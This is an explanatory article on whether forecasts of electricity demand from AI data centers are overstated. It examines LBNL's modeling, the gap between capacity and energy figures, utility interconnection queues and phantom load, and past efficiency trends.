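# Are forecasts of surging electricity demand from AI data centers overstated?

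## What do the forecasts say, and how are they made?

A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that store data and run software for remote users. Servers use the largest share of its electricity, and the rest goes to storage drives, network switches, cooling and power conversion. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cooling and power conversion accounted for 31% of the electricity used by US data centers in 2024. Those data centers used about 192 terawatt-hours in total that year, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Forecasts for 2030 range from about twice that amount to more than four times as much, with artificial intelligence (AI) accounting for most of the increase, and utilities are using such forecasts to plan power plants and lines. Critics say that many of the planned data centers are speculative,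 that chips and models keep getting more efficient, and that forecasters have overestimated computing's electricity use before.

The expectation of steep growth is recent. US data centers roughly doubled their electricity consumption between 2000 and 2005, but it hardly changed from about 2010. It stayed near 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, even though the industry was expanding fast, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Consumption stayed flat because companies were moving out of their own server rooms into large shared or cloud facilities, which had better cooling and kept their servers busier. AI ended this plateau because AI models run on accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and a server packed with these chips draws far more power than a conventional one. By 2017 operators had installed enough of these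 servers to raise the national total, which reached 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023.

Much of the confusion about these forecasts comes from mixing up two units. A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a customer draws electricity at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount used over a period. A steady load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor and can supply around 750,000 US homes, by the rule of thumb in Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025). Grid engineers use gigawatts because plants and lines have to cover the highest draw, while comparing data centers with national consumption requires terawatt-hours.

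### Counting the servers

Both US estimates above come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a government research laboratory. Congress requested the lab's 2024 report in the Energy Act of 2020. In it, Shehabi and colleagues use a bottom-up model, which calculates the total from the number of machines and the power each one draws. They contrast this with top-down estimates, which start from national or regional energy statistics, and with extrapolation, which carries an older estimate forward. They prefer the bottom-up method partly because it does not count projects that have yet to choose a power supplier. Its weakness is that it needs many inputs, and the industry publishes few of them.

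The Berkeley model starts from shipment data and forecasts that Smith and colleagues take from market-research firms, chiefly International Data Corporation (IDC) and Omdia. Annual server shipments rise from 5.9 million in 2024 to 10.6 million in 2030. IDC's server forecast stops at 2029, so Smith and colleagues extended its trend by a year. IDC forecasts that accelerator shipments will grow from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. These counts are uncertain because analysts often estimate revenue first and then divide by a modeled average price, and because firm orders reach only six months to two years ahead. In recent releases IDC cut its unit forecasts for 2030 by as much as half while raising its revenue forecasts, because buyers are moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. For custom chips such as Google's TPU, IDC has only world totals. The model counts all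 of those chips as running in the United States, although Google runs some of them abroad.

Shipments then feed a stock of working machines, the installed base. New servers join it each year, and servers that have reached the end of their service life drop out:

$$IB_t = IB_{t-1} + S_t - S_{t-L}$$

Here $IB_t$ is the installed base in year $t$, $S_t$ is that year's shipments and $L$ is the service life, which Smith and colleagues set at five years for AI servers with accelerators. By this method, the US had 30.9 million servers in 2024, including 4.2 million with accelerators. The projection for 2030 is nearly 19 million AI servers and 29.6 million conventional ones.

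Next comes the power each server draws on average over a year:

$$P_{avg} = U \cdot P_{op} + (1-U) \cdot P_{idle}$$

$P_{op}$ is the server's power draw when it is working, $P_{idle}$ is its draw when it is waiting, and $U$ is its utilization. Smith and colleagues set idle power for AI servers at 20% of the manufacturer's specified maximum. In their main case, servers that train models run at 80% utilization. Inference servers, which answer users' requests, reach only 20% by 2030, because operators must install enough of them for the busiest hour and many sit idle at other times.

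A hypothetical example shows why idle time matters. An inference server with a rated maximum of 10 kW draws 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle. At 20% utilization it averages 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 kW, half of which is idle power. If idle power were 3 kW and utilization 30%, the same server would average 4.5 kW, about 40% more.

The last step multiplies the average power of each type of machine by the number of machines and by the 8,760 hours in a year. It then adds up the results and multiplies the total by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. The national average PUE falls from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030. Facilities for AI equipment are already near 1.14, so a wrong assumption about cooling would change their estimated energy use only slightly.

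With this model, Shehabi and colleagues projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, or 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity. In the June 2026 update, the central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3%. Most of the increase comes from two more years of growth. The update's figure for 2028 is 464 TWh, close to the middle of the old range.

Smith and colleagues also changed their assumptions a few at a time, which shows where the result is fragile:

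| Change to the central case | US data centers in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 TWh | |
| 15% fewer accelerators shipped | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
| 15% more custom AI chips shipped | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| AI servers last four years, not five | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| Inference servers busier, AI servers idle at higher power | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
| All low values together | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
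| All high values together | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

The assumptions about idling and utilization affect the total most and are among the least certain. The 20% figure for idle power is based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a large chipmaker confirmed it. Other industry experts told the Berkeley team that the true share might reach 50% in commercial service, because operators keep servers ready to respond faster. There is hardly any measured data on utilization. The 2024 report assumed 40% for inference servers, and the Berkeley team lowered that figure on expert advice.

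The range of 521 to 843 TWh covers only some of the possible outcomes. Chip shipments vary by only 15% within it, and Smith and colleagues deliberately leave out technical breakthroughs, market reversals and shortages of grid power. A collapse in AI investment could put consumption well below 521 TWh.

### From 649 terawatt-hours to 148 gigawatts

Consumption of 649 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year is an average draw of about 74 GW. Data center operators ask utilities for much more capacity than they use on average, because they want backup equipment and room for maintenance. Smith and colleagues put the typical use of a grid connection at around 50% of its capacity, a figure they describe as poorly documented. Dividing 74 GW by 0.5 gives 148 GW of connections in 2030.

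A journalist could call either 148 GW, the connection capacity needed, or 74 GW, the average draw, "data center demand". Reading 148 GW as a constant draw would give about 1,300 TWh a year, close to a quarter of US electricity and double what LBNL projects. A planner who mistook 74 GW for the capacity needed would plan for half the necessary connections. The 2024 report makes the two easy to confuse because its summary converts 325 to 580 TWh into a "total power demand" of 74 to 132 GW, which is capacity at 50% use, not average draw. The same 74 GW therefore corresponds to 325 TWh in the 2024 report's low projection for 2028, where it is capacity, and to 649 TWh in the 2026 report's projection for 2030, where it is average draw.

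Energy use can also change without a change in capacity. In the case where AI servers are used more heavily and draw more power, consumption rises by a fifth to 782 TWh, but connection capacity stays at 148 GW because the machines are the same.

### Other forecasters, other totals

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the power industry, publishes scenarios under the title *Powering Intelligence*. Smith and colleagues report that the scenarios in its February 2026 revision range from roughly 390 to 800 TWh of electricity use by US data centers in 2030. EPRI's outlook has more than doubled since the 2024 edition, according to Zhong (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT168.

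The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projects in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that data centers worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, and will then account for about 3% of world electricity demand. This projection is close to the agency's 2025 one, although investment has boomed since then. Capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expects it to rise another 75% in 2026. The IEA attributes the small change in its projection to bottlenecks in grid connections and chip manufacturing, and it expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to last through at least the end of 2027. It sees more potential for demand to exceed its projection after 2030. Evans (2026), in *"Largest energy shock in history" is "turbocharging" electrification*, reports that the agency's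 World Energy Outlook of November 2026 also left its main scenarios for the energy system little changed from the year before.

The IEA's 2025 report projected that US data centers would use only about 430 TWh in 2030, compared with LBNL's 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues say that the agency's method broadly resembles their own, and they attribute the difference to assumptions about chip and server shipments. LBNL's higher forecast is hard to reconcile with the IEA's world totals. LBNL has US data centers growing 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, which leaves about 250 TWh of the IEA's world total of 485 TWh for every other country. In 2030, LBNL's 649 TWh would leave about 300 TWh of the IEA's 950 TWh for the rest of the world. Demand from data centers outside the US would then grow by less than 4% a year while US demand grew by more than 20%. If LBNL is right about the US, the IEA's world figure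 for 2030 is probably too low.

Forecasts from banks and consultancies are mostly at the upper end of the range. McKinsey's 2024 forecast for 2030 is close to LBNL's central case. S&P expects more than 180 GW of US data center demand in 2030, and Bank of America expects data centers to add roughly 125 GW of load over five years, according to Utility Dive (2026). Forecasts from Goldman Sachs, Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey were all higher than BloombergNEF's 106 GW for 2035 in a comparison in Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). Some of these figures count installed capacity and others count load, so differing definitions may explain part of the spread, which is about 100 GW among estimates of 2030 capacity.

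### Why BloombergNEF's forecast keeps rising

BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research firm, forecasts data center capacity by estimating how many announced projects developers will finish, and when. James (2026) points out in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* that the firm's forecast for US capacity in 2035 rose from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December and 194 GW in July 2026, roughly two and a half times the figure from 15 months earlier. The firm now forecasts 118 GW for 2030.

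BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) attributes the latest jump mainly to the list of announced projects, which grew by 101 GW in about seven months. Early-stage projects had also driven the December increase. A forecast made this way rises when developers announce more projects, and announcing a project costs much less than building one. BloombergNEF does discount the list, and it acknowledges the risk that many of the developers are inexperienced. Companies that have never built a data center are behind 52 of the 100 largest projects, and those 52 total 87 GW. By the firm's estimate, the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centers in a year. At that pace, even the base case would require developers to build 48 GW of their own gas generation by 2035.

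In July, BloombergNEF added a second scenario based on expected sales of AI chips. It projects 325 GW of new data center capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the US, if nothing else constrains growth. The base case has about 144 GW in 2033, which is 63 GW less, and reaches 194 GW in 2035. BloombergNEF treats the chip scenario as an upper bound and attributes the gap to energy constraints. The scenario covers only AI servers, so the true shortfall would be larger. Faster replacement of old chips or more chips going abroad could close the gap. So could lower chip sales, which would mean that the chip forecast was overstated, or record construction, which would mean that the base case was too low.

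The firm's outlook for 2030 is less of an outlier in energy terms than its recent revisions suggest. Bu, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, equates its 118 GW with about 12% of US electricity. LBNL's 148 GW of connections corresponds to 11.8%. The two differ by 30 GW in capacity but, if they use similar national totals, hardly at all in consumption.

BloombergNEF's global forecast is well above the IEA's. In November 2026, its *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projected that data centers' electricity consumption would almost quadruple to 2,354 TWh by 2035, or 7% of global demand. That increase implies a starting point near 600 TWh, compared with the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025, so the two may already differ on how much data centers use today.

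### How recent forecasts have fared

So far, only short-range forecasts can be checked against actual consumption. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, world data center consumption grew 17% in 2025, in line with the agency's projection, and consumption at AI-focused centers grew 50%, while total world electricity demand grew 3%.

Forecasts of capacity were too low. BloombergNEF counted more than 47 GW of installed US capacity at the end of 2025, 16% above its own forecast. The largest miss was in Texas, where it had expected 7.4 GW and counted 8.9 GW. S&P Global (2026) reported that its 451 Research unit had expected US data centers to need 58 GW from the grid by the end of 2025 and then found 64.4 GW, including cryptocurrency mining.

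LBNL's energy estimates, by contrast, fell. The 192 TWh for 2024 is at the low end of the range in the earlier report, and Smith and colleagues also slightly lowered their figures for previous years. They revised the estimates because fewer GPUs had shipped in 2023 and 2024 than they had thought, and because they now assume that inference servers are used less heavily. They did not lower their outlook for 2028, so it now implies faster growth. Consumption grew 14% from 2023 to 2024 and would have to grow about 25% a year after that to reach 464 TWh in 2028.

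These results are compatible because capacity can exceed forecasts even when consumption does not. The IEA notes that operators fill a new data center with servers gradually and often request a bigger connection than they need at first. LBNL's consumption estimate for 2025, 234 TWh, equals an average draw of 27 GW, while estimates of capacity that year are 47 GW from BloombergNEF and 64 GW from 451 Research. None of the national figures for data centers is metered, so when LBNL revises its past figures, it is comparing one model run with a later one, not with measured consumption.

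Utilities meter the country's total consumption, which grew 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, after a decade of much slower growth. Data centers accounted for about half of the 2025 increase, according to IEA figures in Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. The share is similar in LBNL's model, with 42 TWh of new data center consumption in a national increase of just under 100 TWh.

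The forecasts diverge from here. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that US consumption will rise close to 2% in 2026, and its *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts about the same rate each year to 2030. That would add about 435 TWh between 2025 and 2030. In LBNL's central case, data centers alone add 415 TWh, which would leave almost none of that growth for electric cars, heat pumps, air conditioning and new factories. The IEA's older forecast that US data centers will use 430 TWh fits easily, since their added consumption would be a little under half of the growth. LBNL calculates its 11.8% share using a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, that total US consumption will grow about 5% a year, more than double the recent rate. If data centers reach 649 TWh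 and all other consumption grows by just 1% a year, total US consumption will rise about 2.8% a year, faster than in either 2024 or 2025.

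## How much of the electricity that developers request will be used?

Developers have asked US utilities for far more power than any of these forecasts include. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie counts 1,066 GW of data center requests, according to the technology news site Techstrong.it. That is about seven times the 148 GW of connections that LBNL projects for 2030, and 83% of the capacity of the country's utility-scale power plants. Much of it is phantom load, which is requested power that nobody will use.

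Phantom load arises because requesting power costs a developer far less than getting connected late. A developer who needs one site therefore applies to several utilities and builds wherever the terms are best or the connection comes soonest. The utilities cannot tell which requests are duplicates because developers generally do not disclose their alternative sites, as the energy research nonprofit RMI notes in *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* Other applicants are speculators without a tenant, and even serious developers often request more power than they will need.

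Suppose a developer asks four utilities for 500 MW each and builds one data center, which never draws more than 250 MW. The requests total 2,000 MW, eight times the data center's peak draw. The utilities could remove 1,500 MW of the excess by comparing their lists. They would discover the remaining 250 MW of excess only after the data center had been running for some time.

### Georgia Power's queue, from request to meter

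Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, has to report on its large-load queue every quarter. Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026) gives the position at the end of March:

| Stage | Load |
|---|---|
| All large-load projects in the queue, through the mid-2030s | 73.1 GW |
| Projects with a contract or a formal request for service | 12.4 GW |
| Committed projects that have broken ground or opened | 8.5 GW |
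| Load that committed customers have scheduled for 2027 | 4.6 GW |
| Load that committed customers have scheduled for 2026 | 1.9 GW |

The last two rows add up the schedules of the 31 committed projects. These totals are small mainly because data centers fill up slowly. One customer with a contract for 1,429 MW started service in 2024 and plans to draw 768 MW in 2026 and 1,146 MW in 2027.

The drop from 73.1 to 12.4 GW, by contrast, occurs because more than 60 GW of the queue is still in what Georgia Power calls technical review. RMI notes that these developers have made no binding commitment and may be negotiating with other utilities too. Some of this load will turn out to be real. The March list included an uncommitted project of 3,210 MW, and in August Georgia Power submitted a signed contract for exactly that amount (*Executed Large Load Contract Filing*, 2026). If the two are the same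 project, one customer has committed to load equal to almost a fifth of the utility's 2024 summer peak.

Other projects leave the queue just as suddenly. Utility Dive reported that 14.3 GW left in the third quarter of 2025, while commitments grew. Kadoa's *US Datacenter Tracker* shows that the utility's commitments doubled from 6.2 to 12.4 GW in the two years to March 2026, but the queue almost quadrupled, so the committed share of the queue fell from 32% to 17%.

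Georgia Power discounts the projects in its queue, weighting each by the probability that the developer will choose Georgia, that it will then choose Georgia Power, and that the project will reach operation. Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, compared the model's results with metered load on behalf of the state regulator's public interest staff. The 2023 forecast put large-load demand in 2025 at 5.5 times the actual figure. A later forecast, still made more than a year ahead, was more than double the actual figure, and the February 2025 forecast was 84% too high. Even the forecast finalized in August 2025 was 16% above the load metered by the end of July.

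The sample is small (11 projects with 923 MW of announced load), and the July cutoff leaves out any load that customers added later in the year. But the errors are consistently in the same direction. Trokey and colleagues attribute them mainly to data centers that had opened but were drawing less power than they had scheduled. Factories in the same queue drew about as much as expected.

Georgia Power replies that 21 of its 31 committed projects have broken ground without material delays, and presents this as evidence that its forecast is coming true. But a data center can open on time and still use much less power than its owner announced.

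### Why 28% is still 300 gigawatts

Wood Mackenzie expects utilities and grid operators to commit power to about 28% of the 1,066 GW. That share appears to correspond to the "high confidence" utility commitments in its *US data center pipeline* (2026), which totaled 303 GW in the first quarter of 2026. Hertz-Shargel explains in *US utility large-load pipelines* that this category includes projects that are under construction or have a financial commitment, but also projects in advanced discussions that the utility is confident will go ahead. The total therefore reflects what utilities expect to connect, and data centers may use much less.

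The 303 GW that utilities have committed to large loads is twice LBNL's figure for connections in 2030 and well above BloombergNEF's 194 GW for 2035, though critics of the forecasts often cite the 28%. The total is also growing fast, since Wood Mackenzie's earlier counts were 116 GW and then more than 160 GW.

Other estimates of the real share vary widely, partly because they start from different lists. Reuters Plus' *Welcome to the biggest power build-out since WWII*, an advertising feature made for Wood Mackenzie, says that 63% of the 434 GW of projects that developers have disclosed, or 273 GW, is under active development. Disclosed projects are far fewer than the requests utilities hold, but the 273 GW is close to the 303 GW. Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) is more pessimistic and forecasts that less than half of the announced pipeline will materialize by 2035.

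Some individual utilities are even more skeptical. PSE&G in New Jersey expects to connect only 10% to 20% of its queue, according to Energy Central's *PSE&G large load pipeline jumps 47%, to 9.4 GW*. Exelon, which owns several utilities in the eastern US, cut its data center queue by nearly 40%, to about 11 GW, in July 2026.

### What utilities include in their forecasts

Utilities drop most requests before they make their forecasts. In *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) at the consultancy Grid Strategies added up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with the federal energy regulator. These planners expected the national summer peak to rise by 166 GW between 2025 and 2030, to more than 900 GW. The same exercise had put the expected rise at 24 GW in 2022 and 64 GW in 2024.

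Utilities expect data centers to account for about 90 GW of the increase. Market analysts whom Wilson and colleagues consulted expected no more than about 65 GW, based on chip shipments and lists of projects. The utilities' figure is about 25 GW, or 40%, higher. One of the main benchmarks dates from May 2024, and forecasts have risen since.

Newer estimates still mostly support the lower number. BloombergNEF forecasts 118 GW for 2030, 71 GW more than it counted at the end of 2025. LBNL's central case adds 415 TWh between 2025 and 2030, or about 59 GW of peak demand if data centers run at a load factor of 80%. At the same load factor, 90 GW of new load would use 631 TWh a year, more than LBNL's high case adds. The exception is S&P's forecast of more than 180 GW in 2030, which implies growth well above 90 GW.

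The filings also contain an odd ratio. Load factor is average load divided by peak load, so for new demand it is

$$LF = \frac{\Delta E}{8.76 \times \Delta P}$$

where $\Delta E$ is the added electricity use in terawatt-hours a year and $\Delta P$ is the added peak in gigawatts. The utilities' forecasts imply 96%, as if nearly all new customers ran at full power day and night. The Virginia utility Dominion measured 82% for its large data centers in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80%. With 166 GW of new peak, the difference between 96% and 80% is more than 230 TWh a year, about as much as all US data centers used in 2025. Not all of this is error. In New York, electric heating adds winter consumption without raising the summer peak, which pushes the ratio up. Wilson and colleagues suspect that some planners also assume load factors near 100% for data centers, which they call unrealistic.

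### What happens when a request costs money

Data center developers had requested 30 GW from AEP Ohio, a utility with a typical peak demand of 10.5 GW. In 2025 the state regulator approved a large-load tariff that required developers to provide proof of their finances, pay nonrefundable study fees and agree to exit fees. According to RMI, developers then signed new contracts for 5.6 GW. Including 12.2 GW from earlier contracts, AEP Ohio now has 17.8 GW under contract through 2035.

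Comparing the 30 GW of requests with the 17.8 GW under contract makes the requests look firmer than they were. If the 30 GW excluded load already under contract, as RMI's account suggests, developers followed through on only 19% of those requests. The contracted load is still very large for AEP Ohio, and is more than three times the 5.3 GW of grid demand that S&P Global estimates for all Ohio data centers in 2026. AEP Ohio's forecast for 2030 fell by about a third after the tariff, to 7.6 GW.

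PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. It has no queue for large loads and relies on requests from utilities, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's electricity customers, complained that the utilities applied widely varying standards and that their combined requests far exceeded national forecasts.

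PJM tightened its rules for the forecast it published in January 2026. Projects due within three years now need a firm commitment, such as a service contract or a construction agreement. PJM counts only part of the load from later projects unless they show milestones such as control of the site. Only firm projects can affect the capacity auctions, in which PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, according to a PJM presentation (2026).

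Screening removed a good deal of the large-load growth that PJM's utilities had forecast. *Planning*, a chapter of PJM's 2025 annual report, says the utilities forecast 55 GW by 2030, while PJM projected up to about 30 GW from data centers after its own evaluation. The first figure includes other large customers, so the two are not fully comparable. The effect on the total forecast was modest. PJM lowered its near-term estimates by up to 2.6% and raised the one for 2035 by 3.3%, according to a headline relayed by PA Environment Daily (2026). Judging by figures from the American Public Power Association (2026), lower large-load estimates accounted for about half of the reduction for summer 2026, and weaker economic forecasts accounted for most of the rest.

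PJM's utilities have since lowered their large-load forecasts again. As a result, a planned purchase of backup supply for data centers could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The purchase covers only the gap between expected demand and supply, so it could shrink by about 90% even if the forecasts fell by much less.

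### The Texas discount

The queue is even longer in Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, is tracking 474 GW of connection requests, more than five times its record peak demand. About 90% of the requested power is for data centers, which is more than 30 times S&P Global's figure of 13.5 GW for the grid demand of all Texas data centers in 2026.

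ERCOT found that large loads due between 2022 and 2024 came online about 220 days late on average, and that data centers eventually reached only about half the load they had requested. For its 2025 adjusted forecast, ERCOT therefore delayed contracted loads by 180 days and counted 50% of the requested amount. A data center with a contract for 1,000 MW from January 1, 2028 would enter that forecast as 500 MW from the end of June. Overall, ERCOT's forecast for 2030 included 37% of requested load.

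ERCOT's 50% figure comes from data centers that opened, so it corrects for oversized requests but not for abandoned projects. It therefore works only on a list that has already been screened for projects unlikely to be built. Applied to all 474 GW of requests, it would still give more than two and a half times the record peak. The sample also predates most of today's gigawatt-scale campuses, whose owners may fill them faster or slower.

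Texas has also responded with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, that requires new data centers to disconnect when the grid is under extreme stress, as St. John reports in *Data-center power forecasts climb to unreachable heights*. This requirement lowers the load that ERCOT must be able to serve in an emergency, however much electricity developers request. More recently, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit data centers seeking connections.

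### Do utilities gain from high forecasts?

Regulated utilities earn a return on the money they invest in plants and lines, so a higher forecast can justify a larger and more profitable investment plan. According to S&P Global, AEP Ohio's parent company said in 2025 that it would add $16 billion to its five-year plan, for a total of $70 billion, partly to serve firm data center demand. St. John describes Georgia Power and Dominion using their forecasts to argue for gigawatts of new gas plants.

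Critics have pressed this case hardest in Georgia. In late 2025, Trokey and colleagues found that contracts under the state's new large-load rules backed only about 1,900 MW of the generation that Georgia Power wanted to build or buy. Many older contracts let customers leave without penalty. In testimony, the Sierra Club and Southern Alliance for Clean Energy (2025) also objected to the company securing supply for uncommitted load. In April 2026, Georgia Power (2026) asked permission to seek another 2,000 to 6,000 MW.

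These critics also have interests, since they represent customers or campaign against fossil fuels. A motive to exaggerate is weak evidence that a forecast is wrong. The comparison of forecasts with metered load is much stronger evidence, and it shows that Georgia Power overestimated.

Utilities argue that a power shortage is worse than excess capacity. Synapse Energy Economics, a consultancy hired by the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, modeled the PJM grid under several levels of demand. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in the worst case, PJM would expect power shortfalls on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its planning standard. Wood Mackenzie counts 78 GW of committed data center load in PJM and only 36 GW of dependable generation in development, according to ECD Online's *Is data centre development outpacing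 the grid?* The utilities' argument is sound if the load arrives, but whether it will is disputed, and modeling a worst case doesn't show how likely it is.

The utilities have a stronger case when they count only signed contracts. Georgia Power's 12.4 GW of commitments equals three-quarters of its 2024 summer peak, and AEP Ohio's 17.8 GW exceeds its typical peak by about 70%. Even if customers in both states drew only half of what they signed up for, as in Texas, the two utilities would need large amounts of new supply. The main disagreement is over how much to build for customers who haven't signed contracts.

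### Late, canceled or moved

Many of the statistics that critics cite do not separate delayed projects from canceled ones, even though a delay makes a forecast wrong for a few years rather than permanently. Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracks 190 GW of data center projects, estimated that up to half of those due by 2026 might not open by the end of the year. JP Morgan found in May 2026 that developers had not started building more than 60% of the capacity planned for 2027. RMI rightly cites both figures as signs that near-term forecasts are too high, but neither shows how much of that capacity will open in 2028 or 2029.

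Georgia's records distinguish cancellations from delays. Of the 135 data center projects that had entered Georgia Power's queue, 33 had left by late 2025, removing 11.3 GW of announced load. Developers had canceled 16 of these and postponed four indefinitely, and the utility had made no offer to nine. Delays averaged only about seven months, roughly what the company had assumed. Trokey and colleagues conclude that cancellations distort the forecast more than delays do. They add that some developers may have taken their plans to another state, in which case the load would still add to national demand.

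The consultants preparing an independent forecast for PJM had to decide what becomes of demand that the grid cannot serve on time. Stover and Patria (2026), in *PJM Data Center Capacity & Peak Demand Forecast*, apply this rule:

$$D_t = \min(C_{t-1}, D_{t-1}) \times (1 + g_t)$$

Stover and Patria apply the growth rate to demand or to the most that power, chips and materials allow, whichever is lower. If demand is 100 GW, the limit is 80 GW and growth is 17%, the next year's figure is 93.6 GW instead of 117 GW. The missing 20 GW is not added back in later years, because they assume that efficiency gains, slower adoption or higher prices absorb part of it. A forecaster who treated the 20 GW as delayed would get a much higher result for the 2030s.

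Grid constraints are delaying data centers in both Europe and the US, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). To sort their queues of connection requests, some authorities in the major markets require a financial deposit or proof that a project is mature. Others hold competitions for scarce capacity or offer faster connections to data centers that can reduce their power use. Texas has begun to study requests in batches, but BloombergNEF has not yet seen evidence that this helps.

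Many developers are planning their own gas plants instead of waiting for a grid connection. Wilson and colleagues report that in late 2025 only 9% of the planned US data centers that Wood Mackenzie tracked included on-site generation, but these made up a third of the planned capacity. If their developers withdraw their requests to utilities, the grid will have to supply less electricity, but the data centers will use just as much.

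## Will efficiency hold demand down, as it did before AI?

Even a data center that fills up on schedule may use less electricity than planned if its computers need less energy for the same work. Such gains kept computing's electricity use nearly flat in the 2010s, after some commentators had predicted it would soar.

The best-known prediction appeared in a 1999 Forbes article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". People claimed at the time that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that all computers together used 13%, a share that would reach 50% within 10 to 20 years. Energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues checked these numbers in 2002 and found that the correct shares were about 1% for the internet and 3% for all computers, as he recalls in the talk *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2026). Even in 2024, all computing worldwide,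 including personal devices and networks, used only about 6% of electricity, according to Koomey's *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (2026).

The 1999 claims were wrong about electricity use at the time, by a factor of eight for the internet, as well as about future use. Today's forecasters differ far less about current use and disagree mostly about growth.

### The flat decade and how it ended

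By 2020, several widely cited analyses claimed that the world's data centers had doubled their energy use in a decade and would triple or quadruple it in the next. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, published in *Science*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) objected that these analyses extrapolated from demand for computing and overlooked efficiency. They estimated that consumption rose only 6%, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, while the number of compute instances, a standard measure of computing output, rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level.

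Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, lists the sources of the savings. Servers became four times as efficient, and each workload needed only a fifth as many servers because operators ran several virtual machines on one physical server. Storage drives used almost 90% less energy per terabyte, and PUE fell by 25%.

Masanet and colleagues calculated that known efficiency measures could hold consumption roughly constant through one more doubling of computing demand after 2018. At the growth rate of the previous eight years, that doubling would have taken about three years. Masanet warned of a possible sharp rise later in the decade, according to Northwestern University's *Data Centers Use Less Energy Than You Think* (2020). Consumption has since risen sharply. The IEA's estimate for 2025, 485 TWh, is 2.4 times the study's figure for 2018, though the two come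 from different models. If the IEA's projection for 2030 is right, consumption will have more than tripled in the decade after 2018, much as in the rejected extrapolations.

An earlier forecast for the US proved too low. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016), in a previous edition of the LBNL report, estimated that US data centers used 70 TWh in 2014 and expected them to use 73 TWh in 2020. Their more optimistic scenarios put 2020 consumption as much as 45% lower. LBNL has since reduced its estimate for 2014 to about 60 TWh, but its estimates for 2018 to 2020 are now above every scenario in the 2016 report. By 2023, consumption was 2.4 times the forecast for 2020. Shehabi and colleagues explain that the scenarios did not capture the rise of AI.

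Koomey and Masanet, the researchers who did most to correct overestimates of computing's electricity use, also co-wrote the 2016 report, which was an underestimate because they assumed that recent trends would continue.

### Fifteen times the work

Koomey separates the two trends with an identity:

$$\text{electricity use} = \frac{\text{computations}}{\text{computations per kWh}}$$

Electricity use rises when computing grows faster than efficiency. Between 2010 and 2018, computing grew 6.5-fold and efficiency about 6.1-fold, so electricity use rose by 6%.

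With AI, efficiency and the amount of work are both growing far faster than before. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while consumption at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. If efficiency improved exactly tenfold and tasks stayed equally difficult, the amount of work would have grown 10 × 1.5 = 15-fold. Major AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier, so the average user would account for five times as much work.

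However, tasks also became more difficult. Video generation, reasoning (in which a model works through a problem at length before answering) and agents that carry out many steps on their own can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Suppose that every task in the first year is a simple query. In the second year, a simple query uses a tenth as much energy as before, but one task in ten is an agent job that uses 100 times as much as a simple query does that year. The average task then uses 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.09 times as much energy as in the first year, so a 50% increase in electricity would cover only 38% more tasks.

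The fifteenfold figure is also calculated as if all the electricity went to answering requests, but some goes to idle servers and a good deal to training new models. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that training used about 40% of AI servers' electricity in 2023, and expected it to use slightly more than half by 2028.

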